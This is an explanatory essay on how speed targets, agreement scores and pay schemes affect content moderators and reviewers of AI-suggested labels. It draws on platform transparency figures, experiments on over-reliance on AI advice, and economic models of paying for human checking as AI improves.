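Large social media platforms have for years used speed targets and agreement scores to manage content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Users report these posts, or software flags them as likely violations. Many moderators work for outsourcing firms, some of which also sell data annotation. Sama, for example, used to handle most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

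### Targets at the outsourcing firms

Several public accounts of the targets date from 2019 and concern firms working for Facebook, now part of Meta. Moderators at Genpact in Hyderabad, India, told Reuters that Facebook set a target for the average time per decision and reassessed it from time to time. In The Hans India's version of the story (2019), one moderator said they also had to be 98% accurate "on massive targets".

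Cognizant employed about 1,000 Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona. They earned $15 an hour, handled hundreds of videos a week and risked dismissal if they made more than a few errors, according to CRN's *Cognizant*, which summarizes an investigation by The Verge. Vice adds that they got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day.

Outsource Accelerator reports that Cognizant's own contract with Facebook set an accuracy target of 98%, which its site in Tampa, Florida, consistently missed. A firm in that position has a reason to dismiss moderators with low scores. If its own staff re-check the moderators' decisions, it also has a reason to want few errors found.

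Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave the business (Newton, 2019, *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*). But the 98% figure isn't unique to Cognizant. Sutherland's advertisement *Social Media Giant Gets 60% Faster Moderation & 98% QA Accuracy* describes moderators who regularly beat a 98% target while resolving cases over 60% faster. An advertisement is poor evidence that the moderation was good, but it indicates what clients ask for.

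Moderators' pay varies widely. In 2019, Accenture paid moderators of Arabic YouTube videos in Hyderabad at least 350,000 rupees a year, then about $5,000. Of the 19 US moderators in *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, 58% earned $90,000 or more. Their pay is probably a poor guide to pay for outsourced work, because the group is very small and 42% of it worked directly for a major technology company.

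### Predicting the auditor

A moderator's accuracy score measures how often their decisions match an auditor's. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), the company audits random samples of decisions by both its reviewers and its algorithms, and compares them with its "expectations for policy enforcement". A moderator whose job depends on such a score does best to decide as the auditor would, even when they read the rules differently.

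Auditors make mistakes too. The Google paper *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) treats auditors' subjective judgment and bias as a risk to the audit.

If an auditor gets 97% of decisions right, a moderator who never makes a mistake would score 97% and miss a 98% target. If the moderator is also right 97% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, they would agree on only 94.2% of yes-or-no decisions. To agree on 98%, both would have to be right about 99% of the time. Moderators who regularly score 98% must therefore either be getting mostly easy posts or have learned to make the same decisions as their auditors, including some of the wrong ones.

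Learning from an auditor is often good, since the auditor may know the rules better. The score becomes a problem when a moderator has good reason to disagree. A moderator who is 70% sure that a post breaks the rules, but knows that auditors usually leave such posts up, is likely to score higher by leaving it up.

The closest test of this effect involves volunteers on X's Community Notes, who write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. The platform judges them partly by whether their ratings match the eventual consensus. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) finds that contributors with minority views tended to conform strategically and that people engaged less with controversial content. The platform's model for combining ratings also made worse predictions. These are associations, so something else may have contributed. Paid moderators could be under more pressure to conform, because they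 need the job and may not be free to skip controversial posts.

A small audit also makes the score depend heavily on luck. If the firm re-checks 50 of a moderator's decisions each week and requires 98% agreement, the moderator is allowed one error. A moderator whose true agreement rate is 98% would fail about one week in four, while one whose true rate is 95% would pass more than one week in four.

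Each error marked in such a sample lowers a moderator's accuracy score by two percentage points, so moderators who can contest errors have good reason to, whether or not the auditor was right. Contesting can correct an auditor who was too harsh, but it can't correct decisions that the moderator and auditor both got wrong, because nobody has marked those as errors.

Re-checking may also fail to improve decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, cites a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board randomly chose 5–10% of draft opinions for quality review, but the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back on appeal. Legal opinions take far longer than moderation decisions, so the result may not apply to moderation.

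### Fewer moderators and different work

Much of the work described in 2019 is now disappearing or changing. In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* reports that this share is expected to reach about 90% by the end of the year.

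Covalen, a Dublin firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, announced in April that about 700 jobs were at risk, after 300 redundancies in late 2025. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in the company's next report, according to Social Media Today.

Drecksler (2026) reports that the number of TikTok moderators covering the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the company's report on the first half of 2026. Not all of the lost jobs have gone to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere.

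Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item within a defined scope, unless the law requires a person to decide, and that human effort has shifted from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide. Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 show a more mixed arrangement. Automation made 86% of removals of ordinary posts on Instagram in the EU, but nearly half of all removals were spam. Excluding spam, the automated share was 74%. It was 44% for dangerous individuals and organizations and 35% for restricted goods such as drugs and firearms.

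When moderators find a violation, they record which policy it breaks, and Meta uses these labels as training data to improve its algorithms. Before launching a new AI tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and human reviewers assess what it would have done. If a tool already in use shows unusual numbers of actions or successful appeals, Meta may have people label a sample of its recent decisions. Both kinds of review are much like checking AI-suggested labels.

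If moderators have learned to predict their auditors, an AI trained on their decisions will pick up the auditors' habits too. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the people who measure an automated system share its rulebook, training pipeline and tools. If they all misread a policy in the same way, measured accuracy rises and successful user appeals fall, so the mistake makes both figures look better.

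Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI systems often remove acceptable posts, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams have half the staff they used to (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since an average can hide poor results in particular languages. Meta's comparison also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake.

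### What platforms report about automated errors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy. A platform can re-check a random sample of its decisions, or it can assume a decision was correct unless a user got it overturned. The second method costs almost nothing, and a platform can improve its result by granting fewer complaints.

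Meta uses an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions it later reverses. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* uses "enforcement precision", a measure of how often Meta's enforcement is right. TikTok has published two different figures, one in a statement (TikTok, 2025) and one that Social Media Today quotes.

| Platform and period | Reported figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
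| Facebook and Instagram in the EU, first half of 2025 | 4.1% | Automated actions later reversed |
| Instagram posts by EU language, same period | 6.1% (Spanish) to 22.1% (Danish) | Automated actions later reversed |
| Facebook and Instagram worldwide, first half of 2026 | about 91% and 92% | Enforcement precision |
| TikTok, first half of 2025 | 99.2% | Accuracy of its moderation systems |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 97.6% | Automated decisions "confirmed as correct" |

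Ranking the platforms by these numbers would be a mistake. Meta's precision figures imply that 8–9% of its enforcement was wrong, about twice its overturn rate, although the two figures cover different periods and regions. A gap would be expected because many people never complain. Meta also says that some of the posts it restored had not been removed in error, and that some errors never lead to a restored post.

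Users who do complain often get the decision reversed. On Instagram in the EU, Meta received about 1.49 million complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025 and restored about 559,000, or 37%. The share was 59% for adult nudity and sexual activity but 16% for hateful conduct. These figures include removals by people, and some restored posts relate to complaints from earlier periods. Across all platforms, companies have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed since the law took effect, according to the European Commission.

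These percentages are a poor guide to the error rate for all removals, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they can win. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of successful appeals is still useful, because it sets a minimum for the number of wrong removals. In their example, a platform removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were made for reasons other than a wrong removal. This holds however few people appealed, but a low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few errors.

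A similar calculation works for violations that the platform missed. If it removed a million violating posts and later confirmed that it had wrongly left up another 140,000, it caught at most 87.7% of the violations. Precision doesn't count these misses. On Instagram, people who had reported posts that Meta left up asked for another review about 515,000 times, and Meta then removed the post in about 8% of cases.

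Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles users' complaints, disagreed with the platforms in more than 1,700 cases, according to Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. These cases show that some errors get past the platforms' own checks, but they don't show how many, because they include only disputes that users chose to pursue.

None of these figures measures how often moderators overrule the software when it flags a post, or how long they spend deciding. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint and 29 hours to act on a notice of illegal content, but those times include time in a queue. Even a published rate of cleared flags would be hard to interpret without correct answers for a sample of posts, just like an acceptance rate in label review.

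### Comparison with label review

Moderators and label reviewers both work under speed targets and agreement scores, often for a vendor that has to meet a client's target. The moderation accounts are further evidence that a vendor's contract can depend on such a score. They don't show how much a quota lowers accuracy, because none of them compares the same moderators under different targets.

A moderator who gives the same answer every time is easier to detect from accuracy scores than a label reviewer who approves every AI suggestion. Meta's software selects posts for review partly by how likely they are to break the rules, so a queue can contain many violations and many acceptable posts. If 60% of the posts break the rules, a moderator who removes everything will score 60%, well below a 98% target. A reviewer who approves every label from an AI with a 1% error rate will score 99% and pass.

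The difference shrinks when moderators only check removals an AI has already made. A moderator who confirmed every removal in a random sample would score about 92% at Meta's reported precision for Instagram. They would miss a 98% target at TikTok's 97.6%, but pass at 99.2%.

Time pressure may also lead moderators either to remove posts or to leave them up, whereas approving is almost always the quickest option for a label reviewer. A moderator can remove a video as soon as a clear violation appears, but has to watch to the end to be sure there isn't one. However, leaving a post up may take fewer clicks, since moderators who find a violation also have to record the policy it breaks. A short time limit could therefore lead to too many removals of some kinds of post and too few of others.

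Software can help moderators record the policy faster by suggesting one, but a nearly correct suggestion may be hard to catch. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people reporting illegal posts got AI help that cited a similar but wrong section of the law, such as § 111 instead of § 130. A moderator who accepted such a mistake would correctly remove the post but add a wrong label to the training data.

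Moderators have a reason to stop looking that most label reviewers don't have, because the material can be distressing. In *I've Seen Enough*, the US moderators spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially upsetting images, significantly more than a comparison group of technology support workers and data labelers. Almost 90% of the moderators had handled material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children.

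In Barcelona, one lawyer represents about thirty current or former TikTok moderators who are seeking damages from their employer, Majorel, part of the French group TP (formerly Teleperformance). One woman was still taking antidepressants two years after her dismissal, according to La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026). A moderator who decides after a few seconds of a violent video may be trying to meet a quota or to avoid seeing the rest. Poor checking by moderators is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of pay and targets than poor checking by people reviewing emissions tables would be.

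When a platform wrongly removes a post, the person who posted it can complain, and these complaints reveal some of the errors that moderators and auditors both missed. Label review usually lacks this check because nobody outside the project both knows about a wrongly approved label and has a reason to object, so the client has to look for those errors itself.

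## Experiments that varied pay, time or the effort of correcting

Four recent sets of experiments varied people's pay, their time or the effort of correcting a mistake, and tested how they handled an AI's answers. Small payments for each correct answer made people better at resisting the AI's errors, while bonuses for high overall accuracy did little. A time limit and an extra step for corrections both led people to correct fewer errors.

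### An extra step for corrections

In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues randomly chose which participants had to type in the right value after rejecting a suggestion. Each person reviewed ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. (They used the first three tables to test whether an AI's early record affects later checking. Starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones made no meaningful difference.)

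People who had to type a value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Typing added little work, since people who found an error had often already seen the right number in the table. Beck and colleagues point to a similar pattern in surveys, where people learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and start to avoid those answers.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. In a direct comparison, accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, a statistically significant difference. Regressions that adjust for participants' demographics, attitudes to AI and time on the task find no difference. Even a gain of two percentage points would mean only about one more correct decision for every seven people. The requirement seems to have changed which mistakes people made more than how many they made.

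The small gain may not reflect better checking. Most participants wrongly rejected the one suggestion that was technically right but took specialist knowledge to recognize as right. Anything that made people less willing to reject suggestions would therefore have raised accuracy on that table, even if nobody read it more carefully.

A client could easily mistake this kind of change for an improvement. In an invented example, a typing requirement lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50% and the overcorrection rate from 3% to 2%. If the AI is wrong on 50 items out of 1,000, reviewers miss five more errors but wrongly change about ten fewer correct labels. The share of correct labels rises from about 95.2% to 95.6%, even though reviewers catch fewer of the errors the client hired them to find.

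Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the suggestions and others correct the rejected ones. Rejecting a suggestion would then create no extra work for the people judging. This would matter more for reviewers on per-item pay, who lose earnings with every correction, than for these participants, who received a fixed £1.95 for all ten tables. However, the second person would have to read the item again.

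The effort of finding an error matters as well as the effort of fixing it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was drawn on the maze than when they had to follow a written list of directions. In a test with 15 people, the route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. A real labeling tool can't mark errors this plainly, because their locations aren't known in advance, but it can show the evidence for a label next to the label.

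### A 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily and a right answer that takes some thought. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Participants could ask a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation with each answer. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people who asked the AI followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without access to the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

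The second experiment tested how time pressure affected 485 people. For each puzzle, 228 of them, chosen at random, had 30 seconds and a countdown, and the rest had no limit. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the AI, for comparison.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Share of puzzles on which people asked the AI | 53.9% | 49.9% |
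| Right advice followed, when people asked | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when people asked | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points when the AI was available and by 14 when it wasn't. It did not make people follow wrong advice more often. This may be good news for vendors that use countdowns, because it suggests that hurrying people doesn't make them more gullible.

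But rejecting a wrong answer produces a correct label only if the person then finds the right one. Shaw and Nave also pooled data from all their experiments and looked at cases where people asked the AI and got a wrong answer. Under the time limit, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. In another 13.8%, they rejected the AI's answer and gave a different wrong one. In label review, some of those rejections would count as catches, but the client would still receive a wrong label.

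The pooled figures also imply that people under the time limit accepted the wrong answer in 80% of cases, compared with 72.3% in the table. Unanswered puzzles may explain the gap. The researchers counted them as wrong, and if they also counted them as not following the AI, people who ran out of time would look as if they had rejected its advice. People under the limit also followed correct advice less often, which fits this explanation, since a shortage of time is not a reason to reject a correct answer.

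The time limit probably looks less harmful in the puzzles than it would in label review, because copying the AI's answer to a puzzle also took time. Participants had to open the chat, ask, read the reply and type the answer, all within 30 seconds, so the limit made it harder to rely on the AI as well as harder to think. A label reviewer already has the suggestion on the screen and can approve it with one click, so a time limit doesn't make relying on the AI any harder.

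When an AI is mostly accurate, people's overall accuracy can also give little sign that they are missing its errors. Under the time limit, people who asked the AI about at least two puzzles got 71.3% right when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong. People working alone in the same time got 32.6% right. If the AI had been right on nearly every puzzle, the people who asked it would have scored far above that while still missing most of its errors.

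The emissions experiment had no time limit, but its results weakly suggest the same thing. In the regressions, participants who spent longer on the task approved fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. The unadjusted correlation between time and accuracy is close to zero. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been more conscientious.

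### Bonuses for high overall accuracy

Just before the task began, Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection.

The bonus for the top tenth was a weak incentive. It averaged 7.5 pence per person offered it, less than 4% of the fixed payment. A contest also gives most people little reason to catch one more error, because someone in the middle of the ranking would stay there and still get nothing. Two of the tables were so hard that most participants got them wrong, so many people probably couldn't have reached the top tenth however hard they tried.

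Participants may also have been careful already, leaving little for a bonus to improve. They spent almost a minute on the average table, although they could have approved ten suggestions in seconds for the same fixed pay. Some wrote to the researchers that they found the work itself motivating. Accuracy also varied widely from table to table, which would be unlikely if many people had clicked through without reading. The result is therefore good evidence that a small contest won't help people who are already trying, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who have stopped checking the suggestions.

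Jain and colleagues offered a much larger bonus in their fact-checking study. Raters who completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy received a bonus equal to their hourly wage. The researchers offered it to three groups. One had no help from the AI, another saw its search results and selected evidence, and the last also saw its reasoning and its verdict on whether the sentence was accurate. They compared each group with similar raters who had no bonus.

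On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the bonus did not significantly raise any group's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9% among raters without help, fell from 73.3% to 72.4% among those who saw only the evidence, and fell slightly from 69.8% among those who saw the verdict.

The bonus did seem to help unassisted raters with the sentences that the AI had got wrong. Those offered a bonus rated 67.1% of these sentences correctly, against 61.4% for those without one. The sentences were harder than average, so extra effort may have helped. Resistance to bad advice can't explain the difference, because these raters never saw the AI's answer. The difference only just reaches statistical significance, though, and is one of many that the researchers tested.

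Raters who saw the AI's verdict kept following it when it was wrong. The regression results imply that their odds of correctly rating a sentence the AI got wrong were lower than those of unassisted raters, by about 67% with the bonus and about 54% without it. The bonus thus seems to have helped people think for themselves only when they had no verdict to follow.

Lack of effort doesn't fully explain this, because raters with the bonus took longer in all three groups. The bonus apparently made them slower but no more suspicious of the AI. They may have spent some of the extra time reading its reasoning, which supported the wrong verdict. The raters who had both the bonus and AI help worked a week later than those without the bonus, which could account for small differences.

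Raters could also reach the threshold by luck. Raters in the main experiments averaged about 14 sentences an hour, and a rater who did 14 would need 12 correct to earn the bonus. A rater with 70% accuracy would have about a 16% chance of doing so, and one with 80% accuracy about a 45% chance. Stopping at six sentences, where five correct answers were enough, would raise the 70% rater's chance to about 42%, so the rule gave weaker raters a good reason to do fewer sentences.

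Practice appears to have improved accuracy more than the bonus did. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more fact-checking experience, and their unassisted accuracy on the 280 hard sentences was 74.1%, almost 7 points higher than before. The bonus had raised accuracy by 1.6 points. This suggests that skill limited raters' accuracy more than motivation did, although some of the later improvement could come from weaker raters dropping out.

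### Payments for each correct answer

An older experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that paying more for accuracy reduces over-reliance, and Jain and colleagues cite it as a reason for testing a bonus. In it, 114 people solved hard mazes with the simulated AI. Everyone worked at two rates, earning 1 cent per correct maze for half the mazes and 50 cents for the other half. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. Because everyone experienced the change in pay, the result fits the earlier finding that crowdworkers respond more to a rise or fall in a reward than to its size.

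Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback. Of the 450 participants, 238 chosen at random earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 had neither.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when people asked the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
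| Right advice followed, when people asked the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The share of wrong advice that people rejected more than doubled, and they also followed more of the right advice. So they became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. By contrast, in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses for independent work cut reliance on AI from 50.5% to 13.0% and made people ignore good advice too.

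Even with payment and feedback, people accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers they received. Their accuracy rose more on the puzzle without AI (22 points) than on puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong (15 points). Seeing a wrong answer seems to reduce the benefit of trying harder.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money. Someone who copies the AI's answer and immediately learns that it was wrong has a good reason to check the next one, even without the money. The researchers could also only ask online participants not to use other aids, so some may have looked up the answers once they could earn money.

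Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment without this kind of feedback. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in written text, so the AI almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could decline to answer. For those with money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

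The last of their experiments, with 853 people, is the closest to label review because the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

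A monetary reward raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's answer. It made no difference to people without the AI, probably because a reward can't help someone remember a detail they never noticed. The people who saw the AI's answer had more room to improve, since some of them could have answered correctly on their own.

Two earlier experiments, in which participants chose whether to ask the AI, found similar gains, from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. Participants also asked the AI less often when they had money at stake. In the second experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake.

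These gains are small compared with what the AI's answers cost people. At the rates in the table, someone with money at stake who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents on average over the six questions, while someone without the AI would lose about 4 cents and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

Overconfidence probably explains why the payments didn't do more, since paying for accuracy gives people little reason to check an answer they already believe. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, people can expect to gain by answering only if their chance of being right is above 50%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who had money at stake and could ask the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, but got only 17% of the questions right. Those without the AI rated theirs at 37.7 and got 33% right.

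The sharp drop in declined answers matters for review too, because many annotation projects let reviewers skip or escalate items they aren't sure about. If seeing a suggestion makes reviewers feel sure, they may report very few doubtful items. The effect might be smaller, or at least less harmful, with an AI that is usually right, since people would then often be correct to stop doubting. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested this yet.

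### Why the results differ

The four sets of experiments used different tasks and payment rules, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Task | Payment rule | Feedback after each answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | None reported | No meaningful change |
| Fact-checking | Bonus equal to the hourly rate for 80% accuracy | None reported | No less over-reliance on wrong verdicts |
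| Reasoning puzzles | 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer | Yes | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3% |
| Film questions | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | None reported | Correct answers with AI rose from 7% to 14% |

When people are paid for each correct answer, every decision can earn them money. In a contest or under a threshold, one more correct answer earns money only for someone close to the cut-off, and people usually don't know whether they are close. How the bonus was awarded mattered more than its size, since the largest bonus, an extra hour's pay, did not reduce over-reliance, while 10 cents an answer had some effect.

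The payment rule can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-checkers did slow down in response to their bonus. They also needed to know when to doubt the AI. Jain and colleagues had warned them that it could make mistakes and asked them to be critical, but a general warning doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. The puzzle-solvers learned after every answer whether they had been right, and about half of the AI's answers were wrong, so they soon had strong evidence against trusting it.

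The same feedback might help much less in ordinary label review. If the AI is right on 95% of items, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would be told "correct" 19 times out of 20, and could conclude that checking is unnecessary.

Skill limits what any payment can achieve. In the emissions experiment, participants caught about 80% of the errors that took only a careful look to spot but 31% of those that required understanding the annotation rules, and paying people £0.75 doesn't help them apply a rule they don't understand. Similarly, in the experiment with photographs of building entrances, the bonus clearly helped only people who had the full rules. The puzzles, by contrast, need no special knowledge, and the large gain on the puzzle without AI suggests that many people could solve them once they had a reason to try.

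Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and that skeptical participants caught more errors. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to accept its wrong answers. Recruiting skeptics would have a likely drawback for vendors, because skeptics in the emissions experiment also rejected more correct suggestions. Neither study can prove that skepticism causes better checking, because the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them at random.

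### Ordinary annotation work

None of the four sets of experiments tests per-item pay or a throughput quota over weeks of real annotation work. Participants reviewed ten tables, solved seven puzzles, answered six film questions or rated sentences for a few hours. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short for fatigue to show, and that typing corrections could feel more burdensome as the work goes on.

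The researchers also varied bonuses on top of a fixed or hourly payment. They never compared people who lose income by checking with people who don't, though this lost income is the main problem with per-item pay. Participants on a fixed payment earned more per hour if they finished early, but everyone in the experiment had the same incentive to hurry, so the results can't show how strong it was. The 30-second limit is closer to a real countdown than to an hourly quota.

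The patent study covers years of real work under changing time allowances, but the examiners weren't reviewing an AI's suggestions. A large vendor could fairly easily test reviewers of AI-suggested labels by randomly assigning them to hourly or per-item pay for several weeks, with and without a quota, and comparing how many known errors each group catches. The later weeks would be the most informative, because by then reviewers would have learned how often the AI is wrong and how rarely anyone notices a missed error.

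The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a good labeling AI would be. It erred on four of the seven scored emissions tables, about 40% of the hardest sentences, roughly half of the puzzles and almost all of the film questions. At those rates, a person who checks soon finds an error, and a payment for correct answers often rewards the effort. It would reward checking much less often if the AI were wrong on 5% of items.

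## Paying for correct labels when the AI is nearly always right

If a client pays for correct labels and the AI is already right on 99% of items, nearly all the money pays for labels the AI already got right, so the client has to offer a very large reward to make checking worth the reviewer's effort.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". A person and an AI together might give a firm the best results, but the pay needed to keep the person checking rises sharply as the AI improves. Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, says a rational firm may respond by limiting or delaying its use of AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI to keep people more engaged.

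### What a correct label has to pay

In the model Yin and colleagues use, the reviewer chooses an effort level *e* from 0 to 1, where 0 means submitting the AI's answer unchanged. Effort costs the reviewer *c*(*e*), and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. If the suggestion is wrong, which happens with probability *p*, the reviewer corrects it with probability *q*(*e*), which rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. The share of correct final labels is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), which is the earlier formula with a catch rate that depends on effort.

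In the simplest version, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2. If the client pays *R* for each correct label, the reviewer chooses the effort that maximizes

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2

The best choice is *e* = *Rp*, up to the maximum of 1. Effort changes the final label only when the AI is wrong, so the reward has to grow as errors get rarer. An effort of 0.8 requires a reward of 0.8/*p*. (The units are those of the effort cost, in which full effort on one item costs 0.5.)

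| AI error rate | Reward per correct label | Expected pay per item at effort 0.8 | Expected pay per item at zero effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 15.84 | 15.20 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 79.20 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 799.20 |

In every row, the effort costs the reviewer 0.32 and adds 0.64 to their expected pay. The client pays the rest for labels that the AI got right anyway. Auditing fewer labels doesn't reduce this cost. If the client audits one label in 20 and pays only for those, the reward has to be 20 times as large, so the expected pay stays the same.

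Yin and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for every linear rule, meaning any rule that adds a fixed amount to the reviewer's pay for each correct label. If reviewers care only about their average pay, keeping their effort above a given level requires an expected payment of at least *C*/*p*, where *C* depends on that level.

A similar formula follows from the model of ordinary jobs in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), where careful work always succeeds and minimal work sometimes does. To make careful work worthwhile, the pay for success has to be at least the amount that would compensate for the extra effort, divided by the chance that minimal work fails. If an AI cuts that chance from 5% to 1%, the required pay for success rises fivefold. Fahn and colleagues mostly study an AI that makes minimal work easier, but they say the results would be very similar if it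 made minimal work more likely to succeed. They predict that some firms will stop paying for careful work and offer low-paid, low-effort jobs, even where careful work would have been worth more than the extra effort. In label review, such a firm would still employ reviewers but would no longer pay them enough to look closely.

### Choosing a less reliable AI

If the client doesn't raise the reward, a better AI can make the final labels worse. With a reward of 8 per correct label, the same model gives these results:

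| AI error rate | Reviewer's effort | Correct final labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 98.0% |
| 5% | 0.40 | 97.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 98.0% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 99.1% |

A client whose AI errs on 10% of items would get less accurate labels by switching to one that errs on 5%. The labels would improve only if the new AI's error rate were below 2.5%. Choosing the worse AI therefore makes sense only within a limited range of error rates, and a client that can get an AI with a 1% error rate should use it.

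Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already shown in theory that an employer who wants a person's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides some experimental support. It had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 resumes and randomly varied the quality of their AI advice. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each resume and were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically, effects the paper attributes to the more experienced recruiters. The experiment didn't vary pay, so it doesn't show that the recruiters were weighing rewards. They may have trusted the better AI more.

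Wharton suggests a more attractive option, which is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of items, but all its errors fall within a recognizable tenth of them, where it is wrong half the time. The client can release the other items unreviewed and pay 1.6 per correct label on that tenth. Effort there is again 0.8, and 99% of all final labels are correct, the same as with a reward of 16 on every item. Averaged over the whole dataset, expected pay falls from 15.84 to 0.144 per item.

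One way to try to get this benefit is to send people the AI's least confident labels. How well this works depends on how well the confidence scores predict errors, and in the fact-checking study the AI still got about 8% of its more confident verdicts wrong.

Cachon also recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the model, halving the effort of checking halves the reward needed. That would offset one halving of the AI error rate, and the client would have to speed up checking again after the next improvement in the AI.

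### Other ways of paying for accuracy

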